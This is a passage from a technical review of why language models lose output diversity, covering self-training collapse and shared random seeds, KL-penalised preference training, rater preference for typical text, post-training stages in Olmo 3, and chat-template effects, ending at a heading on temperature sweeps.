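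| Seed rule | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all requests, the same in every generation | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| One seed for all requests, new in every generation | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| A seed per request, the same in every generation | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| A seed per request, new in every generation | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

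Only a seed that was both shared and repeated caused the rapid loss. With such a seed, seven of the eight models, from five families, fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 within three generations. With independent seeds, all seven were at 0.98 or above in the third generation. In StableLM-2-1.6B, the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts at the start, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800. The filter did not stop the phrase from spreading because it checked each text separately and could not detect what many texts had in common.

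Using a new shared seed in each generation reduced the risk of collapse but did not eliminate it. In longer runs of eight generations, one phrase still came to appear in 15 per cent of StableLM-3B's texts, and another in 30 per cent of Minitron-4B's.

Changing the seed after training does not repair the model. When Liu and Han gave the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B a separate seed for every request, its share of unique runs rose from 0.15 to 0.82. But the phrase that had appeared in every text still appeared in 46 per cent of the new texts, because the model had learned it over three rounds of training.

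### What the seed explains about earlier reports

Some reports of collapse within a few generations may partly reflect this sampling fault. Liu and Han examined data released with *Collapse or Thrive*, a 2025 paper in which Kazdan and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B on its own text. The paper's script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time under one seed. At one stage, three quarters of the 12,531 released texts occurred between 54 and 60 times each, close to the 64 copies such a call would produce. The duplicates are strong evidence that requests shared random numbers, but they do not show how much this affected the paper's conclusions.

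The fault cannot explain every fast collapse, because the founding experiment used beam search to generate its text, and beam search draws no random numbers. Liu and Han also point out that the standard text generator from Hugging Face, another common tool, keeps the draws in a batch independent. A reader judging an older result would need to know which program generated the text and how it set the seeds.

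Independent seeds also did not prevent other kinds of decline. Five of the eight models drifted slowly. After three generations, the perplexity of their text, measured by GPT-2-large, which was not part of the training loop, was about 1.3 to 2 times its starting value.

The other three, Granite-3.3-2B and two Qwen models, became incoherent. By the third generation, 93 per cent of Granite's texts contained long runs of symbols, yet its share of unique four-word sequences was still 0.996. This resembles GPT-2's decline under plain sampling, although Liu and Han used top-p. They also penalised repeated words, which pushes a model towards less likely ones. The penalties may have contributed to the incoherence, since Shumailov and colleagues had found that such a penalty doubled perplexity, but Liu and Han did not test this.

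At T = 0.7, the repeated shared seed made almost no difference over six generations. Liu and Han suggest that a shared random number can spread only words that have a moderate probability in many contexts at once, and that cooler sampling leaves fewer of these words.

Lowering the temperature prevented the fast loss of diversity from the seed but caused a slower one. With independent seeds, the fraction of StableLM-2-1.6B's four-word runs that were unique after five generations was still 0.999 at T = 1, but only 0.945 at T = 0.7.

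### How much better settings can achieve

A developer can avoid several losses with little effort by giving each request its own seed and sampling at T = 1 without a cutoff. Unmodified sampling alone preserved most of SmolLM2's variety for nine generations. But it also passes on the model's existing errors, as happened with GPT-2, and it still loses rare content by chance.

Replacing greedy decoding with sampling can reduce degradation without preventing it. *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) trained a model on its own text for 50 rounds and compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.7 and top-k 20. Sampling delayed repetition, but perplexity on human text still rose sharply unless the training data included real data. The paper attributes the rise to random drift. However, these sampling settings also favour common tokens in every round, so the resulting sharpening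 of the distribution could explain part of the rise.

The best temperature also depends on the training loop. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), temperatures of 1 and 2 generally improved performance over the main set-up, while 0.5 had almost no effect.

Training a model on its own outputs can even improve it when they are sampled with both a high temperature and a cutoff. In the programming experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one round of training on the model's own unchecked solutions raised the share of problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved at the first attempt from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent, and the share it solved in at least one of five attempts from 53.5 to 71.6 per cent. Their explanation is that the cutoff removes wrong tokens at positions in the code where only one token is right, while the high temperature makes the probabilities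 of good tokens more even at positions where several could start a good solution.

About 62 per cent of the training examples sampled at T = 2 with no cutoff contained no usable code. Training on this data still raised the model's first-attempt score to 48.1 per cent, provided that the model used a cutoff when answering. The larger gains over five attempts suggest that the model kept useful variety, although they are partly due to each attempt being better. Tests of correctness also cannot show whether rare but valid solutions disappeared.

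Zhang and colleagues ran only one round, and repeating the recipe could reverse the benefit. Suppose the right token has a probability of 99 per cent and nine wrong tokens share the rest equally. If an ideal learner repeatedly trained on text written at T = 2 and top-k 10, the right token's probability would fall to 77 per cent after one round and 21 per cent after three.

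## Experiments: which steps of post-training narrow the outputs

Post-training often trains a model on machine-written text, including its own. Reinforcement learning in effect trains a model on its own outputs, filtered for the highest-scoring answers. Supervised fine-tuning can also use model-written examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, a family of open models whose reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million answers written by two other models.

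The model in the 2022 forum post, text-davinci-002, also fits this description. The correction about how OpenAI trained it shows that training a model to copy highly rated outputs can narrow what it produces, even without reinforcement learning.

Even a mild filter has a large effect when it is applied repeatedly. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and raters accept 90 per cent of the copies of one and 80 per cent of the other. If an ideal learner trains on the accepted copies in each round, the split is 53/47 after one round and 76/24 after ten.

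### The ideal result of preference training

Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, π(y) the new model's, and R(y) the reward. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty maximises:

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the starting model, known as the reference. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the best solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so R(y) − β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the earlier formula for ideal preference training, which in these symbols is:

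π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

If two answers start out equally likely but differ in reward by only 0.1, then at β = 0.05 the higher-reward answer ends up with about 88% of the probability and the other with 12%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, the ratio between the two probabilities is a 44-digit number.

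The reward for an answer doesn't depend on how often the model has given it before. If one joke scores slightly higher than all the others, telling it every time earns the highest average reward, and only the penalty works against this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. The 2022 post describes an extreme case at OpenAI, where researchers trained a GPT model too hard against a network that scored positive sentiment. Its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever opening it received.

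### Why the penalty does not guarantee variety

The penalty keeps the model close to a varied reference, but it does little to stop the model from dropping answers. Suppose that a model stops giving half of the reference's answers, measured by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest. The divergence is then ln 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.035 units of reward, so any larger gain in average reward outweighs it.

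The forward KL divergence, Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)], reverses the roles of the two models and becomes very large when the new model stops producing answers that the reference produced. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences during training. Raising β sharply reduced the divergence used in the penalty, but the forward divergence fell much more slowly, which suggests that the new model was still missing part of the reference's range of answers.

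Some researchers therefore use the forward divergence as the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that this produced several styles of solution, while the usual penalty produced one. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that this is a general rule, showing that either penalty can lead to one dominant answer or several, depending on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. In one of their examples with the usual penalty, a common answer earns a reward of 0.75, and one that starts out about one seventh as likely earns 1. The two end up equally likely only when β is about 0.13. The common answer stays more likely if β is higher, and the better-rewarded one overtakes it if β is lower.

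When two answers have equal rewards, changing β does not change the ratio of their probabilities. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check often gives every correct answer a reward of 1, so the exponential term cancels from the ratio between any two correct answers. If the reference model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the ideal trained model does the same at any β.

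GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs produced only one number by the end, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Under the formula, the ideal result keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. This explains why training didn't correct the imbalance, but not why the other number disappeared, unless the base model almost never wrote it.

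The training process probably accounts for the rest. Without a penalty, every mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, so the mixture the model ends up with depends on the path that training takes. On average, training raises a correct answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability multiplied by the total probability of wrong answers. If two correct answers have probabilities of 60 and 30 per cent and wrong answers make up the other 10 per cent, the more common answer's logit rises twice as fast, and its lead grows. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with a fixed list of answers, two standard algorithms without a penalty end on a single answer with probability 1 if their steps are small enough. A weak penalty may not prevent this.

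A strong penalty can preserve variety, but it sometimes greatly lowers the model's success rate. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with penalty strengths (β) of up to 0.3. On a task called PantryPlan, the strongest penalty kept the diversity score at 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and the model succeeded at least once in eight attempts 82.5 per cent of the time. On a mathematical task, the same penalty held this success rate to 20.7 per cent, while a method that rehearsed earlier correct answers reached 81.6 per cent with less diversity. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation for such differences, which is that staying close to the base model preserves useful variety when that model is capable but prevents learning when it is weak.

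GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a different reward. They added β × log [π₀(z) / π₀(y)] to the reward of each good answer y, where z is a good answer that the reference gives often. This cancels the differences in the reference's probabilities for good answers, so the ideal model gives them all equally often. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers about equally. The effect was less clear in open-ended chat. Two ordinary methods of reinforcement learning lowered the embedding diversity of Qwen3-1.7B from 0.220 to about 0.193. The adjusted reward did not restore it, although the average number of functionally distinct answers rose slightly.

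### Raters prefer typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that small differences in reward are systematic, because people tend to prefer familiar and predictable text. Random differences would matter less, because they may average out over many raters. The researchers tested their claim on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under a base model.

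When two answers were equally correct, raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. A gap of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds that they favoured it by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model, which raises an even chance to about 59 per cent. Some of this preference may not be bias, because equally correct answers can differ in quality and the more typical one may also be clearer.

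In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. With 2,500 pairs, the lowest of these figures is within the margin of error of 50 per cent. These comparisons didn't match answers on correctness, and GPT-4 annotated one of the datasets, so they are weaker evidence about human taste.

To show how this preference could cause collapse, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as true usefulness plus α × log π₀(y), where α is the strength of the taste for typical text. The formula for ideal preference training then becomes:

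π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness / β)

Among equally useful answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature of whole answers. Sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1 + α/β would undo it exactly, but ordinary temperature sampling works token by token and can only approximate this. Raising the temperature would also weaken the model's preference for answers that are better for other reasons.

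The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.05, the formula gives an exponent of 12.4, which would be an enormous sharpening. But they estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total log-probability of the whole answer. For 200-token answers, the matching value of α is 200 times smaller, so the exponent is 1.06 at β = 0.05 and 3.9 at β = 0.001.

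More data would not remove a shared preference of this kind. Skobelev and colleagues point out that chance errors shrink as a dataset grows, but even a perfectly estimated reward would still contain the preference.

### The same steps with different data

Earlier studies had linked post-training to less varied outputs. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, and West and Potts (2025) found that base models gave more diverse outputs than aligned ones. Researchers disagreed about which step was responsible, with some blaming preference training for sameness in stories and others blaming supervised fine-tuning for sameness in reasoning.

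Karouzos and colleagues compared post-training steps across 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion weights and descended from one base model. The Think models were first fine-tuned on reasoning and answers from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward network, and finally reinforcement learning with automatic checks and no KL penalty. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and went through the same three steps with different data, which included answers from several OpenAI models but no written reasoning. Six RL-Zero models went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning.

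Each model gave 16 answers per prompt, at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p 0.95, on 15 tasks that included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The main measure of diversity was the embedding distance between final answers, excluding the reasoning. The table shows each step's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The last row comes from poems that Zhang and colleagues generated with Tulu 3, another open model family.

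| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |
| Tulu 3 70B (poems) | −54 | −22 | not included | 24% after DPO |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the largest loss of diversity in all three lines that used it. This step involves no preference training, so raters' taste for typical text cannot directly explain most of the loss. Their taste could still contribute indirectly, because the teacher models that wrote the examples may have had preference training.

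Fine-tuning can also restore diversity. The Instruct models started from a Think model that was 62 per cent less diverse than the base model, and fine-tuning on broader data reduced that gap to 38 per cent. Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved models towards the diversity of the target data, whether they started with too little or too much.

Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing examples from many models instead of one or two. Their comparison supports this only indirectly, because the Think and Instruct lines also differ in their starting weights and in whether the examples contained reasoning. The broader data also made little difference to the final models, because DPO removed much of the diversity the Instruct models had regained, and both lines finished with about a third of the base model's diversity.

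Reinforcement learning had a small effect on average but a larger one on some tasks. On grade-school mathematics problems, it reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's. Among the RL-Zero models, training on code left 88 per cent of the original diversity on average, while training on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a set format, left 99 per cent. These runs had no KL penalty, yet they did not approach total collapse. The theorem predicts that collapse in the limit of endless training, and real runs stop long before then.

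Measures of wording were misleading about the change in diversity. For stories, a score based on distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 in the base model to about 0.8 in the final Think model, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories among 16, calculated from the same embeddings, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The base model's low n-gram score may be partly due to repetition within its stories, which is common when base models write at low temperature.

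### Tests of reasoning and decoding

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could itself make their answers to the same problem more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so that the model answered immediately. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on the grade-school problems and by about 30 on geometry. Diversity stayed nearly the same on most tasks, so they concluded that the narrowing comes from the weights, not the reasoning format.

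The detailed results for summaries are less clear. Without reasoning, the effective number of different answers on three summarisation tasks rose from 2.2 to 3.0, from 1.6 to 2.3 and from 1.6 to 2.0, compared with 4.2, 3.2 and 5.2 respectively for the base model. The summaries regained some variety, but a judge model also rated them much lower, so the extra variety may have come from bad summaries. The test did not vary the chat template, which could have a separate effect.

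The study tested the effect of sampling settings only on the base model. Switching from that model's recommended settings (temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7) to those used in the experiment lowered embedding diversity by 11 per cent on average. The Think models lost far more, 62 per cent, in fine-tuning, so the settings do not explain the gap between the models. But Karouzos and colleagues did not try higher temperatures on any post-trained model, so their evidence does not fully support their claim that changes at inference time alone cannot solve the problem.

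### When less variety is better

Developers want some narrowing. A model that assigns a claim a probability of 80 per cent should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in 80 per cent of replies and "no" in the rest. Some of a base model's variety also consists of mistakes, and removing them lowers most diversity scores.

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss of diversity remained when they compared only correct answers. On instructions with checkable requirements, 83 per cent remained, so most of the loss was real narrowing. The share was 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics and less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. But the result for code depends on the measure. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, a score for differences in program structure fell from 0.93 among the base model's correct programs to 0.59 among the final Think model's.

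Post-trained models may even give more varied answers than base models once poor answers are excluded. Shypula and colleagues counted only answers that were both valid and different in meaning, and found that preference-tuned models scored higher on this measure. Suppose a base model writes 16 answers, of which four are valid and all different, while an assistant writes 15 valid answers that express six different ideas. The assistant gives more distinct valid answers, even though its valid answers repeat one another far more often. Which model is more useful depends on whether the user can tell good answers from bad ones and how many attempts the user can make.

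Sampling several answers helps less when a model's correct answers are similar to each other. On the grade-school problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, but raised the Think model's only from 93.0 to 93.4. The Think model had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models with equal accuracy. On algebra, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model both solved about 49 per cent of problems at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse, and taking the most common answer raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

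The final Think and Instruct models wrote less varied stories than the base model, but a judge model preferred their stories in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. The RL-Zero models' stories were nearly as varied as the base model's, but no better. On contested questions about values, the final Think and Instruct models kept only 22 per cent of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues caution that a diversity score cannot show which viewpoints have disappeared, and a model could keep a high score while losing some of them.

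## Experiments: why chat templates narrow the outputs

Comparisons between base models and assistants often change both the training and the format. A base model continues a text in which an answer comes next, while an assistant replies inside its chat template and can open the reply with any words. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, warns that such comparisons can confuse the two effects. Researchers can separate them by keeping the assistant's weights fixed and removing the template from the prompt.

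### The same model with and without its template

Yun and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models of up to about 8 billion weights. Each model did nine tasks twice, once with the full template and once with only the instruction, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. In six of the tasks, the models answered questions, completed stories or wrote sentences from given words. They gave ten replies to each of 512 prompts, and the researchers measured the average embedding distance between replies. In the other three, the models wrote 1,024 news items, travel recommendations or book recommendations. GPT-4o labelled each reply with its topic, place or title, and the researchers used the entropy of the labels as the score.

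The table gives three of the nine tasks, with the score under the template first and the score for the bare instruction second.

| Model | Short stories (ROCStory) | Explanations (ELI5) | Book recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.19 → 0.38 | 0.14 → 0.21 | 1.49 → 4.03 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.39 → 0.56 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 4.45 → 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 → 0.37 | 0.12 → 0.24 | 4.30 → 4.09 |
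| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 2.29 → 3.15 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.26 → 0.37 | 0.15 → 0.21 | 2.61 → 4.34 |

The bare instruction gave more varied replies in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The exceptions, all by small margins, were Llama's sentences from given words, Tulu's travel recommendations, and Qwen's news items and book recommendations. Tulu-3-8B-SFT showed the effect after supervised fine-tuning alone, so the effect doesn't depend on preference training.

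Some of the entropy scores are above 4, even though the printed formula divides by the highest possible entropy, so no score should exceed 1. The direction of each comparison is therefore more reliable than its size. For news, the wording and length of the items also varied more without the template in all five models, including Qwen. The gap in diversity persisted across several sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode switched off.

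### How a template could become a cue

Yun and colleagues propose that the chat template's markers become a cue for the narrow range of answers seen in fine-tuning, because the same markers come before every example answer. Without the markers, the model relies more on what it learned from ordinary text.

Suppose that assistant-style replies to a request for news cover science 91 per cent of the time and each of nine other topics 1 per cent of the time, while ordinary text covers all ten topics equally. The effective number of topics is 1.2 if the template guarantees an assistant-style reply, and 3.5 if a request without the template is equally likely to produce either style. But ordinary text that follows a request for news may not be a news item, so removing the template could also produce replies that miss the task.

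Yun and colleagues tracked the entropy of the next-token probabilities over the first 50 tokens of replies to 128 instructions. Entropy was lower with the template, especially early in the reply, where choices matter most because everything later depends on them. However, without the template, it is also unclear whether the next token should begin an answer or add to the instruction, and this uncertainty raises entropy without making the answers more varied.

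*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) provides indirect support from Llama models with up to 70 billion weights. It measures the effective number of next tokens, calculated from entropy instead of collision probability. Base models had two to five times as many effective choices as post-trained models, and at the start of a reply the number could fall from 12 to 1.2. The number also dropped quickly when a base model was given a short opening in an assistant's style, such as "Sure".

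A few words can therefore narrow a base model's outputs even before post-training. A template might narrow them indirectly, by making an assistant-style opening almost certain, which then narrows the rest of the response. But Yang and colleagues always ran the post-trained models with their templates, so their comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the template and how much from training.

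### Taking the template apart

If the cue lies in the special tokens, replacing them should restore variety. Yun and colleagues tested four formats on three models and three tasks:

- the full template;
- a fake template with the same layout, but with invented strings in place of the special tokens;
- a minimal dialogue, with only the plain words "user" and "assistant" before each turn;
- the bare instruction.

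The bare instruction gave by far the most varied replies. The minimal dialogue came second, ahead of both the full and fake templates. A layout that resembles a conversation can therefore be enough to narrow the outputs, even without the exact tokens from training.

The fake template kept more meaning than its description suggests. Llama's version still contained the words "user" and "assistant", and Qwen's kept a system message calling the model a helpful assistant. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the layout from that of the role words. For Qwen, the minimal dialogue also removed both the system message and the special tokens.

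The minimal dialogue also has a simpler explanation. Even a model with no post-training could have learned from ordinary documents that a helpful reply follows the word "assistant". Testing base models with the template would help show how much of the narrowing is learned in post-training. The 2026 paper *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* runs both base and post-trained models with and without the chat template, but it studies decisions instead of diversity.

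### Training with different formats

Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a public instruction dataset and compared five ways of handling the format. In the table, average diversity is the mean embedding distance over the six tasks that use that measure. The last three columns give percentage scores on tests of arithmetic (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval).

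| Treatment | Average diversity | Short stories | Arithmetic | Instructions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template in training and use | 0.42 | 0.36 | 39.4 | 30.9 | 16.5 |
| Same model, bare instruction in use | 0.52 | 0.47 | 23.9 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
| Mixed templates | 0.40 | 0.37 | 43.9 | 53.4 | 26.2 |
| No template in training or use | 0.51 | 0.40 | 43.6 | 31.4 | 12.8 |
| Template, with unformatted text added to training | 0.43 | 0.38 | 39.7 | 31.8 | 11.0 |
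| Base model | – | – | 26.2 | 18.0 | 25.6 |

Mixing templates did not increase diversity. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the role and turn markers that all the templates share. Adding unformatted text, which made up a third of the training data, raised average diversity only slightly. That text may have taught the model how to continue documents without weakening what it had learned to do after the markers.

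Training without a template tests two explanations for the narrowing. If special markers alone cause it, removing them from training should restore variety on every task. If any format can become a cue, the bare instruction should narrow the outputs instead, because it now precedes every training answer. The results fall between these predictions. On questions taken from web searches, diversity rose from 0.50 with the template to 0.72 with template-free training, above the 0.67 that the template-trained model reached with bare instructions. On short stories, template-free training closed only 31 per cent of the diversity gap between the template and the bare instruction, and on another story task only 18 per cent.

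For stories, most of the gain from a bare prompt seems to come from using a format that differs from the one used in training. This weakens Yun and colleagues' conclusion that training without a template performs about as well as bare prompting. The evidence also comes from a single small model, and with that model the bare prompt produced less varied travel and book recommendations than the template did.

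### What the bare prompt costs

When the template-trained model received instructions without the template, its arithmetic score fell from 39.4 to 23.9 per cent, and its score for following instructions fell by almost half. The template-free model kept both skills, so the losses came from the mismatch between training and use. The template-trained model's programming score rose, perhaps because the test supplies the start of a program and the model only has to continue it.

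On five of six tests, the model's score with the bare prompt was closer to the base model's score than to its own score with the template. The exception was MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the format made almost no difference. The extra variety could therefore come from the model partly reverting to base-model behaviour, including some of the base model's weaknesses.

Yun and colleagues next tested whether more varied answers help when the best of several can be chosen. Each fine-tuned model wrote 32 answers to each of 805 questions from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and a separate model trained to predict preferences picked the best one. The template had a higher win rate than the bare prompt at every number of samples, and the template-free model did better than both. For general requests, the bare prompt's variety did not make up for its weaker answers. The test is less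 informative about stories or lists of ideas, where a user may want the whole set instead of the single best item.

### Higher temperatures and requests for creativity

Higher temperatures raised diversity with both formats, but by much less under the template. The temperature formula may partly explain this. If a token has a probability of 99.9 per cent at T = 1 and the only alternative has 0.1 per cent, the first token still has 99 per cent at T = 1.5. Raising the temperature has a larger effect when the prompt leaves several plausible first words.

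The result supports the claim that temperature does not remove the template's effect, but does not show that the extra variety was useful under either format. Yun and colleagues did not score quality as the temperature rose, and both embedding distance and label entropy can rise when text becomes incoherent.

Top-p probably also widened the gap in the main comparison. If the template gives more tokens a probability above 90 per cent, top-p 0.9 removes every alternative at those steps. A comparison without top-p would show how much the model's own probabilities differ between the two formats.

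Asking for creativity inside the template had uneven effects. The table shows results from a 3-billion-weight Llama model.

| Task | Template | Template with a request for creativity | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from given words | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Explanations | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Short stories | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| News topics (entropy) | 0.32 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Travel recommendations (entropy) | 2.10 | 3.51 | 3.13 |
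| Book recommendations (entropy) | 2.15 | 0.95 | 3.23 |

The request nearly matched the bare instruction on sentences and news, and beat it on travel. It barely helped with stories, and it cut the entropy of book recommendations by more than half, possibly because the model associates the word "creative" with a few particular books.

### Different answers or replies that miss the task

Yun and colleagues did not check how many of the varied replies answered the request. A small share of replies that missed the task would be enough to explain a large rise in diversity. Under the template, Llama's replies to the same story prompt were 0.19 apart on average. Suppose 15 per cent of replies missed the task and each of these was 0.9 away from every other reply. The average distance would roughly double to 0.39, about the score Llama reached with the bare instruction, even if the real stories were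 no more varied than before.

Ansari's experiment shows that a small change of format can disrupt a model's answer. Ansari asked models for a random whole number and computed the probability of every number instead of drawing samples. All the instruction-tuned models used their chat templates, but in one condition Ansari started the reply with "Answer: ". Mistral-7B-Instruct then had less than a 0.01 per cent chance of giving a bare number and stopping. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same opening changed the most probable number between 1 and 30 from 12, at 81 per cent, to 15, at 99 per cent, so it did not make the choice more even.

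The experiment also shows that a model's answers can be varied and still valid. After two worked examples, the base version of OLMo-2-7B gave a valid number 99.5 per cent of the time and spread its choices almost evenly from 1 to 30. Its instruction-tuned version spread them much less evenly. In the other 14 pairs of models that gave usable answers, the tuned version was also less even. The difference was largest for gemma-3-4b, whose tuned version chose 17 almost every time.

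A second worry is that a prompt without the chat template takes the model out of its assistant role. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested this by asking eight instruction-tuned models about themselves. With the template, 53 per cent of replies contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI". Without it, 36 per cent did, compared with 12 per cent for the base models. Removing the template also raised claims to have feelings or experiences from 1 to 15 per cent, above the base models' 5.5 per cent.

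By these measures, a model without its template is neither a full assistant nor a base model. Maczan also compared the models' activations, the values the network computes as it processes text. The assistant without its template was, on average, 38 per cent of the way from the base model to the templated assistant. This is only supporting evidence, because the position reflects every difference between the conditions, including the markers. Still, a shift in role would explain both the greater variety and the weaker performance on assistant tasks.

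### Stories that stay on the task

*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) better tests whether stray replies explain the difference. The researchers ran five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights on 53 story ideas from a Reddit forum, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. Each model wrote 50 stories per idea in each format. Every prompt included the first 20 tokens of a story by a human writer, which kept the models writing stories with or without the template.

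The template still lowered diversity, and the difference was statistically significant for every model on every measure, except for one measure of wording in Llama 3.1 8B. Stray replies are therefore unlikely to explain the template's whole effect. Even without the template, the instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories than their base versions, so the template accounts for only part of the loss of diversity.

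This test didn't fully isolate the effect of the template, because the wording changed too. The plain prompt introduced the opening with "The story is as follows", while the templated one included the instruction "Write a story". A model may produce more varied continuations when the prompt reads as a story already in progress than when it asks for one.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also found lower quality scores with the template, but in Yun and colleagues' AlpacaEval test the template improved the answers. The two studies measured quality differently, which may explain the disagreement. Precision, one of the story scores, counts how many generated stories fall close to human-written amateur fiction in an embedding space. A polished but formulaic story could please readers and still score badly on it.

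### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) studied a wider range, from 3 to 671 billion weights, including reasoning models. In a side experiment, fourteen models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. With chat templates, most of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver. Without templates, the models also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

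The result extends the finding to newer models, but it is based on one prompt and a plot of pooled texts, with no score for quality. A wider spread in the pool could mean that each model's outputs varied more or that the models differed more from one another.

For reasoning models, the closest contrary evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues. They made Olmo 3 Think skip its written reasoning, which restored little variety, but they kept the chat template. Stories were an exception: their embedding diversity rose by 0.046, about 14 per cent of the gap to the base model. On mathematics, accuracy fell and the answers implied one another less strongly, which suggests the model was making a wider range of mistakes.

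In their main experiment, Kwon and Zou removed the chat template and gave sixteen larger models short openings with no topic, such as "Actually,". About 7 per cent of the 256,000 texts they collected fell into long repetition, ranging from 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek models to 10.3 per cent for Qwen models. These rates may not apply to ordinary requests, because a bare instruction gives a model more direction than these openings do.

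The texts covered a broad range of subjects, but each family of models tended to produce particular kinds of text. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of the output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, while Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. Removing the template can therefore replace an assistant's usual patterns with other patterns from training, and the text may be more varied but still differ greatly from the range that people would write.

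## Experiments: changing temperature and top-p on finished models

In a sampling sweep, researchers give a finished model the same prompts many times, changing only the temperature or the top-p cutoff, and score the answers for variety and quality. If post-training only made the model's probabilities too sharp, some setting should restore the variety with little loss of quality.

Sampling at T = 1 uses the model's own distribution, so a sweep from 0 to 1 tests whether a low temperature made the outputs similar. Testing the effect of flattening that distribution requires temperatures above 1.

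### Stories and survey answers at temperatures up to 1

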